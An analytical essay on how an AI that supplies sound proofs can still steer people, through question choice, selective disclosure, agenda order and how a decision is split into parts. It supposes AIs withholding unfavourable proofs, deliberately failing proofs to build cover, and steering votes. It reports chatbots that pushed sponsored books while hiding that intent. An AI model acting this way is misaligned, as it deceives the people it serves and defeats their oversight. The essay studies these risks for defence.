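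But after the prosecutor's full and honest investigation, the judge's verdicts are no better than if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result in selling. A car dealer does best with a test drive that shows some customers the car is not for them and leaves the rest just willing to buy, so buyers as a group gain nothing from the purchase.

A stricter judge gains nothing from the investigation either. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt, she is treating a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor's best investigation then leads her to convict the 30 guilty defendants and about 3.3 innocent ones. Nearly 97% of her verdicts are correct, but by her own weighting the 3.3 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals she would have made without the investigation. Her strictness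 does protect innocent defendants, since it cuts wrongful convictions from 30 to about 3. The guarantee for rational listeners covers only the person who decides. In the original example, the judge is no worse off, but 30 innocent people go to prison who would otherwise have gone home.

A judge who is indifferent between convicting and acquitting can also gain a lot from a little more evidence. Suppose that after every "guilty" report she could order a second, independent test that is right 80% of the time. She would get 48 of those 60 verdicts right instead of 30, and her total would rise from 70 to 88. But a prosecutor who expected the second test would design a different investigation. Rival question-setters would also choose differently, because each would have to anticipate the other's questions.

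### When "no answer" is the wrong comparison

The guarantee compares asking the AI's question with asking nothing, but often the alternative is asking a different question. Suppose the court has time for one investigation and would normally order a forensic test that flags every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in ten. With that test, the judge reaches 93 correct verdicts per 100. If the prosecutor gets his own investigation ordered instead, she reaches only 70. She may respond perfectly to the answer she receives, and may even know that the other test would have been better, but she cannot make up the 23 lost correct verdicts by reasoning. The spar manager is in the same position whenever the static test uses up the time for the fatigue test.

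The guarantee also assumes that the listener knows how the question was chosen. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses his investigation before he knows whether the defendant is guilty, but a capable AI may already know. Suppose it knows which of the 100 accounts is true. For each defendant, it makes a list of 59 accounts, made up of the 30 guilty ones and 29 innocent ones, including the true account if that is innocent. It asks, "Is the true account on this list?" and proves that the answer is yes. A judge who believes that the list was made without knowledge of the true account computes a 30/59 probability of guilt and convicts. She therefore convicts every defendant and is right 30 times in 100, whereas she would have been right 70 times with no answer.

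A judge who understands the procedure realises that the answer would have been "yes" in any case, so her probability stays at 30% and she acquits. The two judges hold identical, valid certificates and differ only in their beliefs about how the question was chosen. Some fields deal with this by fixing the question in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the main medical journals accept a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients.

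### Why silence can give everything away

A strong reply to all this is that the judge could ask why the AI proved that the defendant was in the building rather than that he committed the burglary. If the AI could have proved his guilt had he been guilty, and didn't, he is probably innocent.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman knows several facts about his product. He may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom proves that the salesman still ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. The prosecutor, by contrast, must report everything he finds, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) explain in the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*.

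Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows why with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, students can prove theirs, and employers pay for the grade they expect. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will expect a silent student to have a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average silent student has a 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. The average for silent students then falls to about 2.23, then 2.11, and continues down to 2.0. Economists call this unravelling.

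*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) describes the attitude that makes this work, which is to believe the worst that is consistent with whatever the other side has proved. A judge with this attitude acquits when the AI proves only that the defendant was in the building, because 29 innocent accounts also fit that proof. The AI has to prove guilt outright to get a conviction. If it knows the truth and can prove any true statement, it can do that for the 30 guilty defendants only, so all 100 verdicts are correct. Likewise, a manager who responds to the static proof by assuming that the spar fails by fatigue gets the fatigue proof for every spar that would not fail that way.

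To use this policy, the listener must know which decision the AI wants, because "the worst" means the worst for the AI's side. The judge acquits on an incomplete proof only because she knows that the AI wants a conviction. If it wanted an acquittal, she would have to read the gap as a sign of guilt. People who cannot tell what an AI wants may not know how to interpret a gap in its proof. Even when they can tell, and the AI can prove every true statement, the policy has two weaknesses.

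Unravelling can fail when a decision is all-or-nothing. It works in the grades example because a slightly better grade always earns slightly better pay. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider an employer who can only hire or reject, at a fixed wage, and who would hire the average applicant. If no applicant proves anything and the employer hires everyone, the best applicants have no reason to prove their quality, since they already have the job.

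Something similar can happen in the burglary example. If the AI proves "he was in the building" whenever it is true, the judge is right to convict on that proof, because guilt is slightly more likely than not. Since she convicts, the AI has no reason to prove more. This outcome, with 71 correct verdicts, is as stable as the sceptical judge's, with 100. The reader therefore has to adopt scepticism as a policy and make it known, because a reader who simply reacts sensibly to each proof as it arrives may never get the benefit.

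The other weakness is that the buyer may be able to take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In Milgrom's version of this case, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown, but cannot tell how much worse. Similarly, an AI that could prove 200 properties of a piece of software to a reader with time for five could choose the five most favourable.

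### When nobody knows what the AI could have proved

Milgrom notes that his main result requires the buyer to be able to verify both the facts and statements like "I have reported everything I know." Otherwise, the buyer can't tell a salesman who has nothing to report from one who is hiding something.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why company managers withhold information that they could reveal without harming the business. In the version that Ben-Porath and colleagues set out, a manager has evidence with some fixed probability, and a manager without evidence cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news then stay silent, and investors cannot tell them from managers with no news. Investors lower their valuation of every silent company, but not to the lowest possible value, because some of the managers really are uninformed. Smith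 notes that the more likely managers are to be uninformed, the more bad news the others can hide. He suggests that the theory fits drug companies well, because investors cannot predict when clinical results will arrive.

The spar example shows how much depends on this probability. Suppose 60 of 100 spars are fit. After the static test 88 remain, 60 fit and 28 unfit. Assume for simplicity that all 28 would fail by fatigue. Let *q* be the chance that the AI can settle the fatigue question for a given spar. It publishes a proof when the result is good and says nothing when the result is bad or it has no result. The spars without a published proof are then 60 × (1 − *q*) fit ones and all 28 unfit ones.

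| Chance *q* that the AI could settle fatigue | Probability that a silent spar is fit | Decision of a manager who approves above 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | Approve |
| 10% | 66% | Approve |
| 20% | 63% | Reject |
| 50% | 52% | Reject |
| 90% | 18% | Reject |
| 100% | 0% | Reject |

The last row shows unravelling. Approval switches to rejection when *q* rises above about 13%, so a manager who thinks the AI can rarely settle such questions will still approve when it says nothing.

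If the manager thinks that *q* is 10% when it is really 90%, the manager gives each silent spar a 66% chance of being fit and approves it, although 28 of the 34 silent spars are unfit. A manager who makes the opposite error rejects every silent spar, including 54 of the 60 fit ones. Assuming the worst does no harm in Milgrom's model, because the salesman can always prove that a fit spar is fit. In Dye's model the salesman sometimes has no evidence to show, so assuming the worst can lead the manager to reject fit spars.

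In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as theory predicts for Dye's case. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A company that chooses a safety design once every few years gets very little such feedback.

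A sender may also be able to both design the question and stay silent about a bad result. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2023) studies a sender who designs a test of a project's quality. The test produces evidence only some of the time, and the sender can pretend that it produced none. When the test produces evidence rarely enough, the sender chooses a pass/fail test that reveals only whether quality is above some threshold. A single certified yes-or-no question has the same form, so its answer does not show how far above or below the threshold a case falls.

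### Which case fits a stronger AI

Milgrom's result fits an AI well when everyone knows that the AI could have produced the missing proof. This becomes more common as AI gets stronger. Once Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a missing proof for a similar library would reasonably raise suspicion. Ten years ago, it would have meant only that nobody had found the time to write one. As provers improve, *q* rises towards 100% for familiar types of question, so a missing proof becomes more informative.

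Time helps in the same way. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Hyun Song Shin in which a firm may receive proof of a project's success or failure at any of several dates. The longer the firm says nothing, the more the market suspects it is hiding a failure. Similarly, the manager can infer a good deal more from a missing fatigue proof after a month of computing than after an hour.

Dye's case fits better when people have no good estimate of what the AI can do, which is also more common with a stronger AI. An AI can show that it has a proof by producing it, but it cannot show that it has none, because some true statements have no short proof and a failed search looks the same as no search. The reader's estimate of *q* comes mostly from the AI's past performance, which the AI controls. An AI that wanted to be able to withhold proofs later would have a reason to fail now at some proofs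 it could find.

Watching the search seems a natural response, because it shows the reader what the AI has tried. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results support this up to a point. They show that letting the sender conceal results changes nothing as long as the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reports. Seeing which investigation was chosen therefore protects the receiver more than requiring the sender to report results.

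Yet in the model of *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), where the sender pays to gather evidence, the receiver always prefers not to see how the sender gathers it. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a possible reason from earlier work: a sender whose research is hidden may do more of it, to counter the suspicion that the published results were selected. This requires receivers to be suspicious to the right degree, and many of Jin and colleagues' receivers were not, so it is a weak argument against logging what an AI has tried.

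Milgrom's buyer and Dye's investor also know what information could be missing. The buyer has a list of the product's features, and the investor knows that there are earnings to forecast. The spar manager can be suspicious about fatigue only after thinking of it. For a new material or a new kind of AI system, the reader may have no such list, and then would not notice an omission. The sceptical policy protects people on the questions they already know to ask, provided they also know which decision the AI wants. It works better on those questions when the AI is stronger, because excuses for a missing proof become less believable. It gives no protection on questions people don't know to ask, which are the ones where they are most likely to want the AI's suggestions.

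## Choosing the options and their order

The prosecutor and the static test both worked by changing what a listener believed. Someone who chooses which options people compare, and in what order, can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Votes in a cycle

Suppose three engineers, Ann, Ben and Cat, must choose one of three designs by majority vote, comparing two at a time.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
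|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are choosing between designs A, B and C. Ann and Cat prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cat prefer C to A, so each design loses to one of the others. The team votes on two designs and then puts the winner against the third. An AI that recommends only the order of the votes can make any design win by holding it back for the second vote.

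| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The design that enters last wins each time. The AI could attach a certificate to every fact the engineers consult, and to the vote counts as well, and the result would still depend on the order. If the team would otherwise have drawn the order by lot, each design had a one-in-three chance, so the AI's residual influence on its favourite is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. (Majority votes on linked sub-questions, as opposed to whole designs, cause a separate problem that belongs with dividing.)

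### How far a series of votes can go

In that example, the AI can reach only designs that somebody ranks first. But when the options vary along two or more scales, a series of majority votes can end at an option that nobody wants.

Suppose a council of three sets spending on roads and parks, in millions. Dora wants 10 for roads and 10 for parks, Eli wants 18 and 10, and Finn wants 14 and 16. Each member prefers proposals closer to their ideal on a graph with roads on one axis and parks on the other. The table shows how far each proposal is from each member's ideal.

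| Proposal (roads, parks) | Total | Dora | Eli | Finn | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 12 (current budget) | 26 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | |
| 14, 9 | 23 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.0 | Dora and Eli |
| 8, 13 | 21 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 | Dora and Finn |
| 19, 20 | 39 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 6.4 | Eli and Finn |

After three votes the council spends 39 million, although no member wanted more than 30 million, and all three members are further from their ideal than when they started.

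The McKelvey–Schofield theorem, first proved by Richard McKelvey in 1976 and in a related version by Norman Schofield in 1978, generalises this. If options vary along several dimensions and every option loses a majority vote to some other option, majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, needs only weak assumptions: voters' preferences must be continuous, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. He shows that exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions, and that the votes can reach even options that every voter likes less than some alternative. The theorem does not apply to a single scale, such as one budget total. If each voter has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, the median voter's favourite beats every other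 amount.

The theorem shows that a path of votes exists, but it doesn't show that a real chair could get a committee to follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out the conditions an all-powerful chair relies on. The chair must know everyone's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, however wild. Voters must look only one vote ahead and act on tiny differences, as Eli does when he moves from a distance of 10.4 to one of 10.0. There must also be no rule that the current budget enters the voting last. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally has such a rule, and under it the council would reject the 39 million budget by three votes to none. They also show that the closer members' views come to balancing around one point, the more steps and the wilder swings it takes to move the group away from the centre of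 those views.

### Voters who look ahead

Ann, Ben and Cat could also think one vote ahead. In the first order above, B against C and then the winner against A, they can foresee that choosing B leads to A and choosing C leads to C. Ben and Cat prefer C to A, so they vote for C and it wins. An AI that wanted A would then recommend another order, A against C and then the winner against B. Now choosing A leads to A, and choosing C leads to B. Ann and Cat prefer A to B, so they vote for A, even though C is Cat's favourite. Looking ahead changes which order the AI needs, but the AI can still get any of three designs in a cycle.

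With more options, looking ahead gives voters some protection. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that if a chair must announce the whole agenda beforehand, strategic voters will never end at an option that the current policy "covers". A policy covers an option if it beats that option in a majority vote and everything that beats the policy also beats the option. However, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this result assumes one special type of agenda, and that the chair's influence grows once all the types common in parliaments are allowed.

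The protection nearly disappears when the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies. The chair ranks them W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. The first voter's ranking is Z, W, X, Y; the second's is X, Y, Z, W; and the third's is Y, Z, W, X. Z is the current policy, and all three voters prefer it to W, but with three rounds of voting the chair still gets W.

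The proof works backwards from the last round, where the chair proposes her favorite of the policies that beat the current one. The table gives the final outcome for each current policy.

| Current policy | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |

In the first round the chair proposes Y. The voters can see that keeping Z leads to X, while accepting Y leads to W. Two of them prefer W to X, so they approve Y, even though one of the two ranks Y last. The group would be better off if everyone could promise to keep Z, but two members would break the promise in the final round, when Y is on offer.

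Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, such a chair always gets her favourite policy if and only if every other policy has some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions, and adding side payments to any problem makes it hold. The result depends on a known final round; in models where voting can go on forever, the chair has much less power. An AI that helps a committee reach a decision by Friday, choosing each question after seeing the last answer, is in much the same position as this chair.

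### Take it or leave it

A proposer who gets only one vote can still gain a lot if nobody else can make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, study an official who wants the largest budget that voters will accept. If the voters say no, spending returns to a fallback level set by law.

Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 50, the fallback is 20, and the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. A budget of 80 is as far from 50 as the fallback is, so the voter will accept it but nothing higher, and the official gets 80. If rivals could also make proposals, someone would offer 50 and win.

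| Fallback | Largest budget the voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

The worse the fallback, the more the official can get. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, oddly, that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because this raises the fallback. They also warn that "zero-base" budgeting, in which programmes start from nothing at each review, may strengthen the agencies it is supposed to discipline. In another example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The more dilapidated the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for the new one, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition.

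These results come from a model, which Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing on Oregon's school districts. If a district's budget fails there, the district falls back on a base amount that depends on what it spent in 1916. The model predicts that districts with a low base will spend more today, all else being equal. If proposals competed openly, the base would not affect spending.

A rule that nobody acts without a certificate can put an AI in the official's position. Suppose a team wants a design that costs 50, its existing design cost 20, and the AI supplies a safety proof only for a design that costs 80. The proof is sound, and the team is right to prefer the new design to the old one, though only slightly. Unlike the voter in the model, the team can ask for a safety proof for the design that costs 50. But if the AI reports that it looked for one and failed, the team again doesn't know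 what the AI could have proved.

### The flying club

All of this assumes that people vote as the models predict. A large flying club's decision about which aircraft to buy tested that assumption. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, recalls that one member secretly designed the agenda to produce their own favorite fleet. The theory behind the agenda was untested, and the other members' preferences were largely unknown. The club followed the agenda and chose that member's favorite fleet.

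This alone proves little, because the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory experiments, published in 1977. They had learned some of the members' preferences from a questionnaire after the meeting, and they reproduced these by paying each participant an amount that depended on which option the group chose. Only the participant knew that amount. They adjusted the preferences slightly to make the outcome harder to control through the agenda. They used letters instead of aircraft as the options, so that opinions about aeroplanes could not interfere, and gave the groups fewer options than the club had. One agenda was mathematically identical to the club's. When the experimenters changed the agenda and kept the preferences fixed, the groups' decisions changed.

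Plott says that whether the agenda decided the real meeting "can never be answered". To conclude that it did, one has to accept that the laboratory participants' preferences were close to the club members', and that club members turn preferences into votes in the same way as paid participants. The experiments are better evidence that agendas can control group decisions in general than that the agenda decided this meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) states that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

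### One user and an assistant with its own aim

Majority preferences can cycle only in a group, but a person choosing alone may not know what the options are worth to her until she has narrowed them down. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an AI assistant that helps a user choose one of *n* items and has its own payoff from each. Neither knows at first what the items are worth to the user. The assistant asks questions such as "Casual or fine dining?" that split the remaining items into groups. The user gets an impression of each group, modeled as the average value of its items, and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant keeps splitting the chosen group until one item is left.

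Suppose five restaurants are worth 10, 6, 5, 0 and 0 to the user. If the assistant asks her to choose between a group worth 10, 0 and 0 and a group worth 6 and 5, the averages are 3.3 and 5.5, so she picks the second group and ends up with the restaurant worth 6. If the assistant instead names the restaurant worth 5 and asks, "This one, or something else?", she takes it, because the other four average 4.

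The assistant could not have sent her to a restaurant worth 0, because she always picks a group whose average is at least as high as that of the set it came from. The final restaurant must therefore be worth at least the overall average, here 4.2. An assistant that knew her values could get her to choose any restaurant above that average with a single question, "this one, or something else?", so she can end up with 10, 6 or 5. In the model she never wishes she had picked a different group at an earlier step, given the averages she saw, so she may feel well served by a conversation that left her with half the value of the best restaurant.

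The assistant doesn't know the user's values, which makes it hard to choose what to suggest first. Suppose three restaurants each pay it 100 and a fourth pays it 1. The user values the fourth at 3, one of the well-paying three at 1, and the other two at 0. If the assistant first suggests the one she values at 1, the others also average 1. The model assumes that ties go the assistant's way, so it earns 100. If it first suggests either of the two she values at 0, she declines, the average of what remains rises to 1.33, and she will no longer accept the one she values at 1. She ends up at the fourth restaurant and the assistant earns 1. An assistant that always starts with the same restaurant will therefore earn very little with some users.

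The assistant does best by choosing its first suggestion at random. It has a one in three chance of starting with the right restaurant, so it earns 100 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 34 on average. Banchio and colleagues prove that the best policy in general is a series of "this one, or something else?" questions. The assistant picks each suggestion at random from the items that earn it the most, and an item that earns it more is at least as likely to be picked as one that earns it less.

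They compare the assistant's expected payoff with what it would have earned had it known the user's values, and call the guarantee "bounded regret of 1/(*n* − 1)". Regret here means the share of the best achievable payoff that the assistant gets in the worst case, so a larger number is better for the assistant. With four restaurants the guarantee is one third, just below the 34 above, and with 101 restaurants it is 1%.

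That result offers users limited reassurance, because it assumes an assistant that knows nothing about the person and faces the least convenient tastes possible. An assistant that has read someone's messages for a year is closer to the all-knowing one, which doesn't depend on luck. In an article for Bocconi, his university, Banchio concludes that such assistants need some unpredictability to work, and he is therefore wary of calls for full algorithmic transparency. A user whose interests differ from the assistant's could draw the opposite conclusion, because an assistant that must always ask in the same order loses its guaranteed share.

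The result also depends on users judging a group by its average. A user who judged each group by its best member would have immediately chosen the group with the 10. The model suits vague categories, such as "fine dining", better than a short list of named options with a description of each.

### Sponsored books

The sponsored-book experiments offered a short list of that sort, and their design separates the effect of order from the effect of argument. Salvi and colleagues used a catalogue of 5,495 books. Each time a reader asked for something, the chatbot received the five closest matches, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. The search engine showed ten books per page and moved two sponsored ones to the top.

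The persuading chatbot (61.2%) and the search engine (22.4%) differ by 38.8 points. The persuasive text accounts for 34.4 of those points, or nearly nine tenths. The change from a search page to a neutral chat that puts the sponsored book first accounts for the other 4.4, a difference small enough to be chance.

The researchers fixed the sponsored share at one book in five, so they tested the order of a menu and not its contents. Their result therefore doesn't show that menus have little effect. If the chatbot had been free to show only sponsored books, every book chosen would have been sponsored, even without any persuasion.

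Much of the chatbot's persuasion worked in a similar way to leaving things out. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. It was 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the other books, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly, with no reason to read them. These two habits predicted success better than any form of praise, but the models chose when to use them, so the correlation doesn't prove that the habits caused the success. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare and only about 3 points more common for sponsored books, while plausible claims that nobody could verify from the catalogue were 43 points more common. A checker that accepted only supported statements would have blocked the unverifiable claims, but it would have let the chatbot give a true caveat about one book and omit the faults of another.

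When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models toned down all of this and still got 40.7% of readers to choose a sponsored book. Only 14.6% of those readers reported noticing any bias.

### A person who knows what she wants

The weak effect of order on book choices fits the common-sense objection that someone with settled preferences who can see the full list will choose the same thing whatever the order.

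This is correct for one person who ranks all the options consistently, can examine each of them and is free to take any. Whenever her favourite comes up, she chooses it over the option she is holding and keeps it through every later comparison, so the order of comparisons can't change her final choice.

Each part of that description matters. Ann, Ben and Cat all have settled preferences and know every design, but as a group they have no consistent ranking. The same can happen to one person who chooses whichever option wins on most criteria. If price, weight and durability replace the three engineers, her choices form the same cycle. Romer and Rosenthal's voter knows that he wants 50, but 50 is not on the ballot. A user may have access to every option but see them only in groups. Banchio and colleagues show that if she can see the average value of whatever the assistant hides, and leaves when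 that average beats everything on display, the assistant gains nothing by hiding items, but it can still steer her by how it groups them.

The most common exception is lack of time. Suppose an engineer ranks 100 designs consistently but can examine only ten, and an AI that knows her ranking chooses the ten. The AI can get her to pick the design she ranks 60th by showing it with nine she ranks lower, since it is then the best of the ten. If the ten had been chosen at random, her pick would have ranked about ninth on average. The AI can do this with any of her top 91 designs, because each has at least nine below it. In general, if she can examine *k* of *n* options, the AI can get her to choose any of her top *n* − *k* + 1. When *k* equals *n*, it can only get her to choose her favourite, which is the case the objection describes.

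A fallback option narrows this range. If she already has a design she ranks just below the 20th on her list, she will refuse anything worse, and the AI can reach only 20 designs instead of 91. Banchio and colleagues find a similar effect. When a user might leave for an alternative that the assistant can't see, the assistant does best to give every item some chance of appearing. If she has no alternative and takes the recommendations at face value, its best policy is to show her only the item that benefits it most.

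A certificate can also help if she doesn't have time to look at all 100 designs. If the designs are on a fixed list and she can write her ranking as a formal rule, such as the lightest design that carries a given load, she can demand a proof that no design on the list ranks above the one the AI recommends. The AI can then deliver only her favourite or nothing, unless it helped to write the list or the rule.

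## Breaking a decision into parts

An engineer can write "the lightest design that carries a given load" as one formal rule. "Fit for service" is harder to write that way, like most questions institutions have to settle, so people split such questions into smaller ones and combine the answers.

Often people have no alternative to breaking a decision into parts. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write long legal contracts. Grading a contract takes human judgement about whether every passage is right. Paying a lawyer to read a whole contract closely for every grade would cost far too much, so the lawyer can look at only a few pieces.

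Whoever divides the problem chooses the sub-questions, which of them get a certificate, and the assumptions used to combine the answers into a conclusion.

### Nineteen certificates out of twenty

Suppose a spar is fit for service if six claims are all true. Five of them are about a computer model of the spar, in which stress, bending, vibration, buckling and weight must stay within their limits. The AI proves all five. The sixth is that the loads in the model are at least as severe as those the aircraft will meet in service. Nobody can prove that, and the chief engineer gives it a probability of 0.7.

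The conclusion needs all six claims, so its probability is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The AI can truthfully report that five of the six claims, or 83%, have a certificate. It can raise this figure by dividing the spar into eight sections and proving the stress and buckling limits separately for each. Those two claims become sixteen, so with the other three, 19 of 20 claims, or 95%, now have a certificate. The probability that the spar is fit is still 0.7.

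| How the AI divides the problem | Claims with a certificate | Share | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six claims | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0.70 |
| The proved part split into nineteen | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.70 |
| The doubtful claim split into seven, each 95% likely given the others | 5 of 12 | 42% | 0.70 |

The last row divides the doubtful claim instead, for example by type of weather and phase of flight. Seven claims at 95% multiply to 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, so the certified share falls to 42%, although engineers learn the most from this division about where the risk is. It can also mislead, since a manager who sees that every claim is at least 95% likely may not multiply them.

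The value of a certificate depends on how much doubt it removes. If the engineers were already 99% sure of each of the five provable claims, the conclusion had a probability of 0.99⁵ × 0.7 ≈ 0.67 before the AI proved anything, and the five proofs raised it to 0.7, a gain of about three percentage points. Measuring real flight loads until the sixth claim's probability reached 0.9 would have raised the conclusion's probability to 0.86 without any proofs. An AI that certifies whatever is easiest to prove will tend to put its effort where it matters least, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

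Published figures can lack a denominator too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) criticizes an August release of machine-generated mathematics for reporting the computing cost per problem but not how many problems the developers had attempted or how many had failed.

### Proofs that assume each other

Dividing a problem can also produce results that depend on each other. Suppose the AI proves that the spar will not buckle if the wing's skin carries a third of the load, and that the skin will carry a third of the load if the spar does not buckle. Both proofs are correct, and Lean would accept them. But both statements are also true of a wing whose spar buckles and whose skin carries nothing, so together they don't show that either part will hold. A manager who hears that the AI "has proofs for the spar and the skin" would probably think both parts will hold.

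A formal proof of the whole conclusion would expose this gap, because the checker would reject the last step. The gap remains when the AI certifies only the parts and people combine them in their heads.

The most common assumption used to combine the parts may be that they fail independently. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which had five emergency core cooling systems. The cables controlling them ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Suppose each system fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in ten billion. But if one emergency in a thousand involves a fire that reaches all the cables, the true figure is at least one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher. Correct proofs about each system separately could still miss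 this. *Facts vs. Fears* also mentions the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems.

The parts can also use one word in two senses. One proof might define "maximum load" with a safety margin and another without it, and each would be correct under its own definition. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* proposes that anyone who publishes machine-generated results should list the definitions they wrote themselves rather than took from a vetted library. Software can extract that list, but a person still has to compare the definitions.

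### Three judges and two premises

Dividing a question can change a group's answer even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
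| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. The engineers' voting cycle came from ranking three designs, but this problem arises with yes-or-no questions.

The defendant pays if the court votes on the premises but not if it votes on the conclusion, so whoever chooses the procedure decides the case. An AI that persuades the court to vote on each premise, when it would otherwise have voted on the conclusion, has a residual influence of 1 on the verdict.

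More premises widen the gap. Suppose ten people are considering a project that needs ten conditions to hold, and each person doubts a different one. Every condition passes by nine votes to one, although nobody thinks the project should go ahead. An AI steering the group toward approval therefore has a reason to split the decision into many parts.

This kind of steering is hard to spot because either procedure can be defended. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently of the others. If both premises are true, the court reaches the correct verdict about 61% of the time by voting on the premises and 49% by voting on the conclusion. But if just one premise is true, it wrongly orders the defendant to pay 17% of the time by voting on the premises and 11% by voting on the conclusion. A court that worries more about wrongly imposing damages than wrongly denying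 them has a good reason to vote on the conclusion, and an AI steering toward the defendant could honestly offer that reason.

### The order of linked questions

The court might instead settle the three questions one at a time, with each decision binding the later ones. Christian List calls such a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order in which the group considers the propositions (List, 2004, *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*). With the same three judges, the order changes both the verdict and the reasons for it.

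| Order of questions | First decision | Second decision | What then follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, damages | There was a contract | The defendant broke it | The defendant owes damages |
| Damages, contract, breach | No damages | There was a contract | The defendant did not break it |
| Damages, breach, contract | No damages | The defendant broke any contract there was | There was no contract |

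In the last two rows the court commits itself to a finding that two of its three judges reject. That could matter later, when another court relies on the finding that there was no contract.

List proves that path dependence occurs if and only if the decision-maker fails to be rational in certain ways. In the working-paper version, strong path dependence occurs exactly when the starting views conflict with one another, as the court's majority views do. A weaker kind occurs when the views don't conflict, but the decision-maker fails to accept something that follows from them. Under some conditions groups cannot avoid path dependence, and List shows that it leaves them open to strategic agenda-setting and strategic voting.

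A person can have the same problem. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, describe a person as settling several background propositions on the way to a target one. In their account, a framing effect occurs when different presentations lead the person through the propositions in different orders, and so to different decisions. The spar manager may believe that a spar with a proof of strength is fit for service, and also that no spar is fit without a fatigue test. If a spar has the proof but no test, the manager's decision depends on which belief comes to mind first. An AI that opens its message with the proof can get approval from a manager who would have refused if the message had opened with the missing test.

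In List's model, the order of the questions makes no difference if a person's starting views are consistent and include everything that follows from them. A computer can search formally written views for a contradiction and supply a certificate when it finds one. Running this search before the first vote would show the court that its majority views conflict, but the judges would still have to decide which one to give up.

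### Leaving out a branch

The manager also has to estimate the parts that nobody can certify, and these estimates depend on how someone else drew up the list. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes. The tree had six main branches for reasons a car might not start and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

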